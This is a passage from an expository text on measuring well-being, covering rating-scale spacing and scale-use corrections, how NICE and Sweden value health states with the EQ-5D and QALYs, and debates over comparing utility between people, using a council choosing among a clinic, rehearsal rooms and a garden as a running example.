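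*A Happy Probability* suggests asking how close the steps on a rating scale are to equal, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to find out. In April 2026, they asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to use sliders to place the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest equal steps. They scored each person's departure from equal steps as the standard deviation of the gaps between numbers, divided by its largest possible value. Equal steps score 0, and a scale with all its distance in one gap scores 1.

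The average was 0.17 among those who passed the attention and understanding checks. About 36 per cent said they had wanted the steps to be equal, and very few people scored above 0.5. Comparing people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their actual heights gave a similar figure of 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some scoring that kept the answers in order. This fell to about 25 per cent when they limited the scorings to departures from even spacing like those in their survey. The papers' main findings almost never changed sign within that limit if they were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Bond and Lang are therefore right that reversals are usually possible, but a well-supported finding would generally reverse only if people used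 scales more unevenly than they seem to.

The example of G and H is less secure. H overtakes G once the two steps take up 45 and 55 per cent of the scale, a departure of only 0.1. The comparison is rough because the survey concerned a scale with eleven answers rather than three, but a council shouldn't put much trust in a lead this small between two groups with such different spreads.

The relative sizes of effects are also much less certain than their direction. When Bond and Lang assumed bell curves, they found that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers life satisfaction as much as a 1.7-point rise in inflation. Stretching the top of the scale slightly makes a one-point rise in either equally bad, and stretching the bottom slightly raises the 1.7 to about 2.1. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the trade-off between unemployment and income can vary just as widely under plausible scorings.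 This matters to the council because it may already know that a clinic and a garden would both make people more satisfied, and need to know which would raise satisfaction more.

### Correcting the scale with grey circles

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether the steps on a scale are equal. Benjamin and colleagues studied whether your 6 means the same as mine. Their survey of 3,358 people recruited through MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, included 18 *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes, and others asked people to rate things they could see, such as how dark a circle was, on the same 0 to 100 slider they used to rate their lives. People who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their lives higher.

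The researchers found that two numbers describe a person's use of the scale quite well. One, the *shifter*, moves all her answers up or down, and the other, the *stretcher*, spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose the average person rates a pale circle at 20 and a dark one at 80. Chloe rates them at 40 and 70, so where the average person would say *x*, she says 30 + 0.5*x*. Ben rates them at 10 and 90, so he says roughly −16.7 + 1.33*x*. If both rate their lives at 65, Chloe's answer corresponds to 70 on the average person's scale, and Ben's to about 61.

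A handful of circles gives too noisy an estimate of how one person uses the scale to correct that person's answer, so Benjamin and colleagues correct statistics for the whole sample instead. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People's use of the scale differed less around the typical answer for life satisfaction than around the one for anxiety, which explains the contrast. Measured inequality in well-being fell by more than half once they removed both random error and differences in scale use. A council that relied on the raw answers could therefore believe that its residents' well-being was much more unequal than it is.

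The method also passed a factual test, strengthening the match between people's height in ordinary units and their ratings of it from 0 to 100. But only about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question, so someone who rates circles generously can still rate her own life strictly. Vignettes about life satisfaction might capture the rest, but they would bring back Deaton's objection. In The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, which collects reviews of the paper, Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Even with better samples, researchers could show two people the same circle but could not give them the same feeling and compare the numbers they choose.

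### Rates that depend on the question

In all these cases, researchers assume that a feeling lies behind the number and that the scale distorts it. But sometimes the method of asking may largely create the answer. The discount rates Baum cites range from minus 6 per cent to infinity, perhaps because some of the studies observed people's choices and others used surveys.

In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. With continuous compounding, these answers imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Suppose the town's residents answered the same way, and an indoor garden will be worth £1 million to the town when it finishes growing in ten years. At 19 per cent it is worth about £150,000 today, at 120 per cent about £6, and at 345 per cent far less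 than a penny. The council could defend using the ten-year answer because that question most closely matches its decision, but it would then be choosing among the residents' answers rather than just measuring their patience.

Baum suggests that designers in this position could choose the method they think gives the better result. He compares this to how some states make organ donation the default, which raises the number of donors but leaves everyone free to refuse. The designers would then have to decide for themselves whether it is better to care more about the future. Avoiding such judgements was a large part of the reason for asking people.

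## Who values a state of health, patients or the public

In England, much of the job of deciding which treatments to offer falls to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on whether treatments are worth their price. NICE may have to compare a drug that prevents migraines with one that gives cancer patients a few more months of life, so it needs a number for how good or bad each state of health is. It has a list of 3,125 health states with a number for each.

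### Five questions and a price in years

The list comes from the *EQ-5D*, a questionnaire that patients often fill in during drug trials. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). The original version offers three answers to each question, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible states of health. The version released in 2009 offers five, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125. A *value set* is a published table or formula that gives each state one number, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ana can tick the five boxes that describe her health, but she has no say in the number assigned to that state.

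British researchers score states of health by *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If someone answers seven, the state scores 0.7 for her. If she thinks the state is worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years on their own would be as good as all twenty. If she answers four, she would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state scores −0.6.

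These answers also depend on how people feel about time. Suppose a man thinks a year in some state is 0.7 times as good as a healthy year, but discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The years he gives up are the last ones, which he cares about least, so he would accept about 6.4 healthy years in place of ten years in that state, and the state would score 0.64. Chloe might refuse to give up any time with her children, and so score a painful state at 1.

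Nobody could answer thousands of these questions, so researchers ask about a sample of states and fit a formula to estimate values for the rest. The formula that Britain used for decades came from interviews in 1993. For a person with no other problems, it gives moderate pain a value of 0.796 and extreme pain a value of 0.264. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the formula subtracts an extra 0.269 whenever a person has an extreme problem of any kind, which applies to 211 of the 243 states. That deduction accounts for about half of the drop between moderate and extreme pain.

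Multiplying the value of a state of health by the years spent in it gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Ten years in a state valued at 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces. If a drug costs £12,000 more than the current treatment and raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for two years, it gains 0.4 QALYs at a cost of £30,000 per QALY. NICE's usual limit is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

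### Whose values, and values of what

NICE's manuals require the preferences of a representative sample of the British public, obtained by a method that makes people choose. This requirement determines both whose values are used and what is valued. Respondents, most of whom are not in the health state, imagine living in it and decide whether they would give up years of life to avoid it. Their choices give a decision utility, in the sense used earlier.

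Whether to ask patients or the public is a separate choice from whether to ask about experienced or imagined health, and from whether to measure preferences or feelings. A woman with arthritis who imagines being depressed is a patient, but she has no more experience of depression than her neighbours. Members of the public can each value their own present health, so that every answer comes from experience. The woman with arthritis can say how many years of life she would trade to be rid of it, or she can keep a record of how her days feel. She may be cheerful nearly all the time and still be willing to give up three years out of ten to walk in the mountains again.

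The usual argument for asking the public is that taxpayers insure one another. People pay for an insurance policy before they know what will happen to them, so people who might end up in any state of health should shape it, rather than those already in one. Patients also have an interest in the result, and some might exaggerate how bad their condition is if they knew that a low score would help get their drug funded.

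But a sensible buyer of insurance wants to know what she is insuring against. If she greatly overestimates how bad it would be to go deaf, she will buy too much cover for deafness and too little for something else. So the insurance argument supports asking people before they fall ill, but not before they know anything about the illness. An interviewer could first tell them how people who have lived in the state rate it. Paying taxes may also entitle people to decide how much to spend on health and on whom, but it gives them no knowledge of what living with a colostomy bag is like.

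Patients know from experience what their state of health is like. A healthy person who tries to imagine losing the use of her legs may think mostly of the first weeks, and the interviewer gives her only a few short phrases to go on. Someone in her tenth year in a wheelchair knows what life is like long after the loss. But she may no longer remember clearly what walking was like, and a time trade-off requires her to compare life with and without the use of her legs. People with severe dementia can't answer at all.

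The earlier evidence on disability suggests that people who adapt to illness probably come to feel better and also lower their standards, so the public may rate their state of health too low and the patients themselves may rate it too high.

### A cure or seven more years

Suppose the public values life with a chronic illness at 0.5, and patients who have the illness value it at 0.7. The health service can pay for a cure that gives one patient ten years in full health instead of ten years with the illness, or for a drug that lets another patient live seven more years with the illness.

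| | Public's value (0.5) | Patients' value (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure lasting ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs |
| Seven extra years with the illness | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 QALYs | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 QALYs |

The cure ranks first if we use the public's value for the state of health, while the extra years rank first if we use the patients' value. If the state has value *v*, the cure gains 10(1 − *v*) and the extra years gain 7*v*. The gains are equal when *v* = 10/17, or about 0.59, and the extra years rank first at any higher value.

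If each treatment costs £100,000, the cure costs £20,000 per QALY using the public's valuation and about £33,300 using the patients'. For the extra years, the corresponding figures are about £28,600 and £20,400. A health service with a limit of £25,000 per QALY would fund only the cure if it used the public's valuation, and only the extra years if it used the patients'.

Using patients' own valuations of their health does not always benefit them. A high value for life with a disability strengthens the case for keeping disabled people alive but weakens the case for treating the disability. If people have worked hard to live well with an illness, their success would count against a cure. A campaigner for disabled people could reasonably want a low value when arguing for treatment and a high one when arguing for life-saving care.

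A health service would be inconsistent if it used the public's 0.5 to value cures and the patients' 0.7 to value extra years. The two treatments would score almost the same, at 5 and 4.9. A year with the illness would be worth 0.7, and curing the illness for that year would add 0.5. The total of 1.2 is more than the 1 assigned to a healthy year, so keeping a patient alive and curing him would count for more than keeping a healthy man alive for the same time.

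### What Sweden asks

In Sweden, by contrast, the agency that decides which medicines the government subsidises has since 2003 preferred values from people who are in a given state of health over values from people who imagine it.

Kristina Burström and colleagues produced a Swedish value set in 2014 from people's valuations of their own health. In population surveys, about 45,000 people filled in the three-answer EQ-5D and then valued their present health. For the time trade-off question, they imagined having ten years left to live and said how many years in full health would be worth as much as ten in their current state. Nearly every kind of problem lowered the Swedish values less than it lowered the British ones. Anxiety or depression lowered the Swedish values most.

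The differences are large at the bottom of the scale. The worst possible state, with extreme problems in all five areas, scores −0.594 in the old British set and 0.34 in the Swedish one. Keeping someone alive in that state for ten years therefore counts as a loss of 5.9 QALYs in Britain and a gain of 3.4 in Sweden. Moving that person to a state with no problems for those ten years gains 15.9 QALYs in Britain but only about 6.3 in Sweden, where the formula scores a state with no problems at 0.97 rather than 1.

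Experience can't account for all of this difference. The Swedish question allowed answers from zero to ten years, so no one could give their state a score below zero, meaning worse than being dead. The two surveys were also done in different countries, about a decade apart. And people in terrible health who complete a survey are probably coping better than those who don't, which would raise the Swedish numbers.

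Burström and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with the five-answer questionnaire, and their figures show how hard it is to rely on experience alone. Of the 25,867 people who replied to their postal survey, 23,899 rated their health on a thermometer-like scale, but only 13,381 gave a usable answer to the time trade-off. The respondents were in 896 of the 3,125 possible states, so values for the other 2,229 have to be estimated by formula from the answers of people in other states. Most values in the British sets are also estimated this way, but British interviewers can choose which states to describe and make sure that very bad ones are included.

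The Swedish method also differs less from Britain's than it may seem, because it still records how many years people would give up rather than how their days feel. If the woman with arthritis would give up three years out of ten for the mountains, her state scores 0.7 in Sweden too, however cheerful she is. To measure experienced utility, the agency would need something more like her record of how each day felt.

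### The new British numbers

NICE had long wanted to replace the 1993 values. Researchers published an English value set for the five-answer questionnaire in 2018, but NICE declined to use it after an independent check raised concerns about the data and the modelling. NICE recommended starting again under stricter supervision.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 adults from all four nations of the United Kingdom. The interviews took place between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. Each person valued ten health states, and the whole sample covered 102. That gives about 12,000 answers, or about 118 for each state, before the researchers dropped answers that people said they would reconsider.

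Compared with the old set, anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities now take more off a person's score. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from a health economics research organisation, adds that mobility and self-care have become relatively less important, and that pain is still what people most want to avoid. It is tempting to conclude that the British take mental illness more seriously than they did thirty years ago. They may well do, but OHE warns that the questionnaire and the interview method changed as well, and either could have moved the weights. (The Swedes who valued their own health had already put anxiety or depression first. That might mean the British public has come closer to what people with depression report, though a comparison between two countries and two questionnaires can't establish it.)

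The value of the worst state barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but the values of the states above it changed a great deal. Biz and colleagues calculate that the average value across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Most of the values used in NICE's past decisions also rose, and the lowest rose most, so the values are now closer together.

Suppose a hypothetical skin cream takes patients from 0.50 to 0.70 on the old values, and the new values put the same two states at 0.65 and 0.78. The cream's gain falls from 0.20 QALYs a year to 0.13, while the gain from a drug that keeps someone alive in the worse state rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The health service's switch from the public's values to the patients' had the same effect, but here both the old and new values come from the public.

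To find out how much difference the new values would make in practice, Biz and colleagues used them to rerun the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the old scores using a survey of about 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
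|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, no longer life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | Mixed (7 up, 4 down) | Mixed (7 down, 4 up) |

The treatments that lost most were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea and psoriasis. A treatment that had cost £20,000 per QALY would now typically cost nearly £32,000. None of the 11 was for depression, so the net effect on antidepressant treatments is still unclear. Depression now takes more off a person's score, which should help drugs that relieve it, but the scale's narrower range works against any drug that makes people feel better without lengthening their lives.

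NICE expected little harm to patients. It pointed out that 11 results are too few to generalise from, and that most of these treatments gain so few QALYs that a small price cut could bring the ratio back down. It also cited confidential price data, which outsiders can't check. The drug industry was more concerned. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, reports that the association reviewed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or get them only with restrictions. Companies that may have to cut their prices have a reason to warn of this, but the two analyses agree about which kinds of treatment fare worse.

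According to Lamb, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set for its medicine appraisals and guidelines. In its April proposal, NICE had said it would apply the values only to new evaluations and would not reopen old decisions just because the values had changed. Two similar creams could therefore be judged using different values because one company applied a year earlier.

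NICE's own equality review found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis might lose by the change, while people with cancer would probably gain. NICE promised to brief its committees on this and remind them of the flexibility they already have. It defended the change by saying that the new values more accurately reflect what the public now prefers. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to switch for anyone who thinks the public's preferences are the right thing to measure. But the symptoms of a condition such as psoriasis have not changed, and those who think the values should track how patients fare cannot learn from a better survey of the public whether the new values do so more closely.

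The change also fits poorly with the argument about taxpayers. The interviewers asked people to imagine their own lives in poor health, but did not ask how the health service should spend its money. OHE notes that when researchers ask that question about patients near the end of life, many people would rather improve those patients' remaining time than extend it. The new values tend to favour extending it. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can be reluctant to give up years of her own life and still think that a public service should put comfort first. But if the public is asked because they are paying, their view of how to spend the money seems at least as relevant as the number of years they would trade for better health.

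## Comparing one person's utility with another's

The British value set combines many people's answers on one scale and treats the distance between being dead and full health as the same for everybody. A 90-year-old widower and a 30-year-old mother may not lose the same amount by dying, but the scale gives each one unit for a healthy year. This relies on an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim about how one person's utility level or gain compares with another's.

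### Levels and gains

A comparison of levels concerns how well off people are, such as the claim that Ana would be worse off with the garden than Ben would be with the clinic. A comparison of gains concerns changes, such as the claim that having the clinic instead of the garden would help Ana more than it would hurt Ben. Neither kind of comparison determines the other. A millionaire with a raging toothache may be better off overall than a beggar and still gain more from a dentist than the beggar would from a second blanket.

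Adding up utilities requires comparing people's gains but not their levels. If we add 1,000 to all of Ben's numbers, he looks far better off than Ana, but every option's total rises by 1,000 and the ranking stays the same. If we multiply his numbers by 1,000, his preferences largely determine the ranking. A council that wanted to help whoever was worst off would need to compare levels instead.

Suppose Ben and Chloe now agree that the garden is best, the rehearsal rooms are second and the clinic is worst. An adviser works out everyone's utilities from choices between gambles, as we did for the commuter, and gives the council this table:

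| | Clinic (A) | Rehearsal rooms (B) | Garden (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 380 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Chloe | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 391 | 20 |

The clinic comes first. But the gambles show only where the rehearsal rooms lie between each person's worst and best options, which is 95 per cent of the way up for Ana and 55 per cent for Ben and Chloe. The adviser could just as well have written Ana's utilities as 4, 3.8 and 0. The totals would then be 4, 14.8 and 20, and the garden would come first. The council needs a reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other, and it can't get that reason from Ana's choices.

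### What Robbins objected to

The best-known argument that economics can't compare one person's utility with another's comes from Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a case for redistribution that he thought most English economists took for granted. It starts from the claim that the more income a person has, the less he values another pound. It then infers that a rich man values another pound less than a poor man does, so moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, provided it doesn't much reduce what the country produces. Robbins objected to inferring a comparison between two people from a claim about one person.

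If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers bread to beer, they can ask him or watch what he buys. Suppose they disagree instead about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each man may claim to be the more satisfied, and neither can look into the other's mind. A sample of their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could mock or denounce him, but Robbins thought we could not refute him. (The same goes for Edgeworth's belief that the upper classes had a greater capacity for pleasure, so the objection doesn't favour either side in politics.)

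People have drawn three different conclusions from this, and they have different consequences for the council.

One view is that comparisons are meaningless. On this view, people rank things, but there are no amounts of satisfaction behind the rankings, so "Ana gains more than Ben" is neither true nor false. Robbins lends this some support when he writes of a "great metaphysical question" about comparing experiences. An article in Mises Wire attributes the view to the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, and cites a comment Robbins published in 1938 to argue that Robbins did not share it.

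The view that comparing different people's utility makes no sense is extreme, because it implies that there is no fact about whether a man on fire is suffering more than a man with an itch. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that people make similar comparisons within their own lives. A woman deciding whether to have therapy for depression has to compare her present self with a later self who would have different moods, beliefs and desires. If comparing different minds made no sense, her decision would make little sense either. Memory can hardly be what gives her comparison meaning, since it is a way of finding out about the comparison. So the fact that she will remember having been depressed, while no one remembers having been someone else, does not show that only her comparison is meaningful.

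A second conclusion is that Ana's gain really is larger or smaller than Ben's, but nobody can tell which. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists since the 1930s have followed Robbins in treating each mind as completely inscrutable to others. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, argued for the opposite view and thought the profession was strongly biased on this point. If we demand proof, we can't even show that Ben feels anything at all. Robbins himself was willing to settle questions about a man's preferences by asking him, which assumes that the man's words are a fair guide to his mind.

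The third conclusion, and the one Robbins states most plainly, is that comparisons are value judgements, or "essentially normative". He was happy for a government to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and believed that societies built on any other assumption were unstable. But he objected to presenting the assumption as science, and wrote that being told he had the same capacity for satisfaction as his neighbour made him indignant rather than a better democrat. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of the 1938 comment, describes the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender".

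His argument has a gap, because a claim that no one can test might still be factual. Nobody can now find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, but the number is not a value judgement. Even so, the council has to assign Ana a number, and if it can't establish the right one, it has to decide whether it would be worse to err in her favour or against her. So the number it uses will partly reflect its values, even if there is a fact about how much Ana would gain.

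Robbins also argued that, however well satisfaction could be measured, proving that a policy would increase the total would not settle whether the government ought to adopt it.

### People are built alike

Harsanyi thought we could answer the doubt about other minds the way scientists answer similar doubts. If two people behave alike in every respect we can observe, we have no reason to suppose they differ in some hidden respect. He concluded that, after allowing for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we should expect other people to react to things much as we would.

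This is a good reply to Robbins's visitor. If members of both castes wince at the same burns and work equally hard for the same meals, the burden is on him to show a tenfold difference. The same reasoning also explains why we are so confident about the man on fire.

The appeal to shared psychology is much less useful when people really do differ and the question is how much the differences matter. Because Ana is ill and Ben isn't, the council must judge how much more a nearby doctor matters to someone who is ill, which is the comparison it was trying to make. Asking both of them to rate their lives doesn't avoid the problem, since people use rating scales differently. The appeal gives the council a strong reason to reject a weight based on caste, but only a rough idea of whether Ana's stake is five times Ben's or twenty-five.

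### Being Ana or being Ben

Harsanyi also proposed a way to get from preferences to comparisons. It uses *extended preferences*, which rank pairs of a person and an option rather than options alone. For example, someone might prefer being Ana with the clinic to being Ben with the rehearsal rooms. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), Adler calls each pair a "history" and the person doing the ranking a "spectator". Harsanyi's version requires the spectator to imagine having Ana's tastes as well as her health, income and home. Otherwise, a healthy spectator who dislikes waiting rooms would report only that the clinic wouldn't suit him.

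Comparisons of levels follow directly from the ranking. To compare gains, Harsanyi again used gambles. Suppose a spectator called Dora assigns 1 to being Ana with the clinic and 0 to being Ana with the garden. She thinks being Ben with the clinic is as good as a gamble with equal chances of those two outcomes, so it scores 0.5. Being Ben with the garden scores 0.6. Dora therefore thinks the choice of building matters ten times as much to Ana, whose utilities differ by 1, as to Ben, whose utilities differ by 0.1. If she thinks the same about Chloe, she will rank the rehearsal rooms first.

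Another spectator, Evan, agrees with Dora except that he rates being Ben with the garden at 0.54. By his ratings, the choice matters twenty-five times as much to Ana as to Ben, which is enough for him to rank the clinic first. Dora and Evan have the same information, and both have followed Harsanyi's instructions.

Harsanyi expected spectators to agree. He argued, roughly, that if Dora and Evan rank two lives differently, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing. We can add that cause to the description of the lives, and keep adding causes until nothing is left to make them disagree. John Broome objects that a cause of a preference is not the same as something the preference is about. Evan's strict father may have led him to value health highly. Telling both spectators to imagine having had a strict father doesn't remove the effect that actually having one had on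 Evan. Adler agrees that the argument fails and sees no particular reason to expect spectators to agree.

Even if all the spectators agreed, their choices between gambles might not measure how much anyone gains. A cautious spectator will avoid risking a bad life, and her caution will affect the utility numbers just as the cautious commuter's did.

Adler's own objections go further, because he doubts that spectators can do what Harsanyi asks. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Sue could have been rich, male or a playwright, but if the rough date of a person's birth is essential to who she is, Sue could not have been born in Cleopatra's time or Shakespeare's. Harsanyi would then be asking her to choose between two lives she could not have led.

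Sue could leave out the parts of Cleopatra's life that she couldn't have had, but what remains may be too different from that life to show how good it was. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor might, but people want different things from fiction than from their own lives. Sue might rather live the life of a contented accountant but prefer the story of an addict who loses everything and dies in a street fight just after deciding to give up drugs. Or we could ask her to choose without knowing who she is, but she would then lack facts about herself that a well-informed preference requires, such as whether her parents had indoctrinated her.

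This objection matters less for the three neighbours than for Cleopatra, because Ben can imagine being ill fairly easily. Adler's second objection, that a spectator might prefer being Ana for reasons unrelated to how well off Ana is, affects the neighbours more. If Ben thinks it is nobler to endure illness than to play the trumpet badly, his extended preference reflects a moral view and is not evidence about Ana's welfare.

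Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. His spectator cares about Ana for Ana's sake, rather than imagining being her. Her ranking depends on what she would want for the people she cares about and how well she judges their lives to be going. This avoids the impossible choices, since Sue can care about Cleopatra without being her. It also makes clear that the spectator relies on her own idea of a good life. Anyone who thinks comparisons are value judgements could say that Adler has explained whose values they express. He does not claim that all sympathetic spectators will share those values. He builds comparisons from many spectators and allows that some pairs of lives may have no ranking.

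Pivato describes another approach, which requires each person to imagine less. People may be able to judge accurately only the lives of those whose minds resemble their own. Ana could compare herself with a woman who is slightly less ill, that woman could compare herself with somebody healthier still, and so on until Ben. The comparisons would have to be consistent where different chains met. Small errors could also compound. If each link overstated the ratio between two people's gains by 5 per cent, a chain of twenty links would overstate the ratio between the first and last person's gains by a factor of about 2.7.

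### Giving everyone the same range

A council that has given up on looking into people's minds can use *normalisation*, a rule for putting different people's utilities on one scale. The most common version gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens worked out a set of conditions that leads to this rule, under the name *relative utilitarianism*. Ana's utilities become 1, 0.95 and 0, while Ben's and Chloe's become 0, 0.55 and 1. The rehearsal rooms now have the highest total, 2.05, against 2 for the garden and 1 for the clinic.

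Another rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance, the average squared distance from that person's mean. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the 0-to-1 utilities is about 0.46 for Ana and 0.41 for Ben and Chloe. Ana's is larger because she likes the rehearsal rooms nearly as much as the clinic, so none of her numbers is close to the middle. Dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation increases hers slightly less than theirs, and the garden wins.

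Each of these rules amounts to choosing a weight for Ana. If we keep everyone's numbers on the scale from 0 to 1 and then multiply Ana's by *w*, the clinic scores *w*, the rehearsal rooms score 0.95*w* + 1.1 and the garden scores 2.

| Method | Weight on Ana | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's raw numbers | 40 | 40 | 39.1 | 2 | Clinic |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 2.05 | 2 | Rehearsal rooms |
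| Equal variances | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.94 | 2 | Garden |

The garden wins if *w* is below about 0.95, the clinic wins if it is above 22, and the rehearsal rooms win in between. The two normalisations give Ana nearly the same weight, but the weights fall on opposite sides of the lower boundary, so one normalisation selects the garden and the other selects the rehearsal rooms.

Equal ranges are hard to believe as a claim about welfare, because they imply that the choice matters exactly as much to someone who needs a doctor every month as to someone who would mildly enjoy looking at plants. They are better defended as a way to give everyone an equal say, just as an election gives a vote both to people who care a lot and to people who hardly care. That principle is respectable, but it concerns fairness, and a council that adopts it is no longer trying to find out who would gain most.

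The rule also makes a person's weight depend on which options are on the list. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give the example of five children in a kindergarten. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, giving everybody the same range makes one toy worth as much as a life, and the fifth child loses by four to one. If we add options in which each of the other children dies instead, losing a toy takes up a tiny part of a child's range, and the cure wins easily.

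Peitler and Schlag want the social ordering to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, follow individuals' preferences whenever they agree, and treat everyone alike. They prove that no rule can do this while also ignoring preferences about unavailable options and ranking any two options the same way regardless of which others are available. If we relax the last requirement as little as possible, each person's utility has the same range over the options currently available. If we instead relax the requirement to ignore unavailable options, each person's utility has the same range over every option that could ever arise. The second version saves the sick child, but the council would have to decide which options could ever arise, and could change Ana's weight by imagining worse things that might happen to her.

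Even an option that nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose someone proposes a tannery, which Ana rates at −400 on the adviser's scale and Ben and Chloe rate at 0, level with the clinic. Nobody prefers it to anything else on the list, but adding it doubles Ana's range, which halves her weight, and the garden then beats the rehearsal rooms by 2.5 to about 2.08. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of effects like this. They measure each person's range only over options and gambles that are *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other option or gamble is better for someone and worse for nobody. The tannery then makes no difference. A Pareto-efficient option can still change the result. If the town could afford a small hospital, worth 800 to Ana and nothing to the others, her weight would halve,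 and the garden would beat both the rehearsal rooms and the hospital.

A stranger defect of equalizing variances is that listing one option as two can change the ranking. Suppose the architect draws the clinic in blue and in green, nobody cares about the color, and the council lists the two versions as separate options. Each person's range of utilities stays the same, but the extra entry changes the standard deviations. Ana's weight rises from 0.89 to about 0.98, and the rehearsal rooms now rank above the garden.

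### One unit that fits everybody

Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" to measure two people's utilities against. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply one without asking people how they feel.

Money provides the simplest example. Suppose each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some value they put on everything else. Another £10 then adds 10 to anyone's utility, whatever else they have, so we can say that everyone's utility is in pounds. Caradonna and Raines extend this to any change that we can make in larger or smaller amounts. If *x* is a state of society and φₜ(*x*) is the same state with *t* units of the change added, the change is a unit for a person's utility *u* when

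u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state and every possible amount. They call a profile of utilities comparable when a single unit fits everyone in it.

Some profiles fail this test. If a change that pleases one person always hurts another, nothing can serve as a unit for both. A profile of two people with identical preferences also fails if we write one person's utilities as the squares of the other's, because no change adds the same amount to both everywhere.

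The test can rule out methods that economists use. Caradonna and Raines describe three households with different tastes, the third with twice the income of the others, and two taxes that raise the same revenue. One common method scores each household by the money it would need, at a fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is. Adding up these scores favours the second tax, with a loss of about 1.31 against 1.55 for the first. But the scores have no common unit, despite using the same prices. Their logarithms do, and adding those up favours the first tax, with a loss of about 0.65 against 0.88 for the second. The unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, so a 1 per cent increase counts the same for the richest household as for the poorer ones. Some people would consider this fair, but others would dispute it.

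The larger difficulty is that several units may fit the same preferences. Caradonna and Raines examine people who choose between lotteries over sums of money. If the unit is a shift of probability from the smallest prize to the largest, everyone's utility has the same range, as in relative utilitarianism. Other shifts of probability that everyone likes give other weights, which explains why Harsanyi's theorem about adding utilities leaves the weights open. If the unit is a proportional increase in the chance of every prize except the smallest, we get the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome instead of adding them. When preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones that fit.

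We can try this on the town. Suppose the council will choose the building by lottery, and consider a change that gives the rehearsal rooms an extra 10 percentage points of probability. If 7 of the points come from the clinic and 3 from the garden, Ana gains 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, and Ben and Chloe each gain 0.1 × 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.025. Taking this change as the unit gives everyone the same weight. Other mixtures benefit all three residents too, but by different amounts:

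| Points from clinic | Points from garden | Ana's gain | Ben's and Chloe's gain, each | Weight on Ana | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
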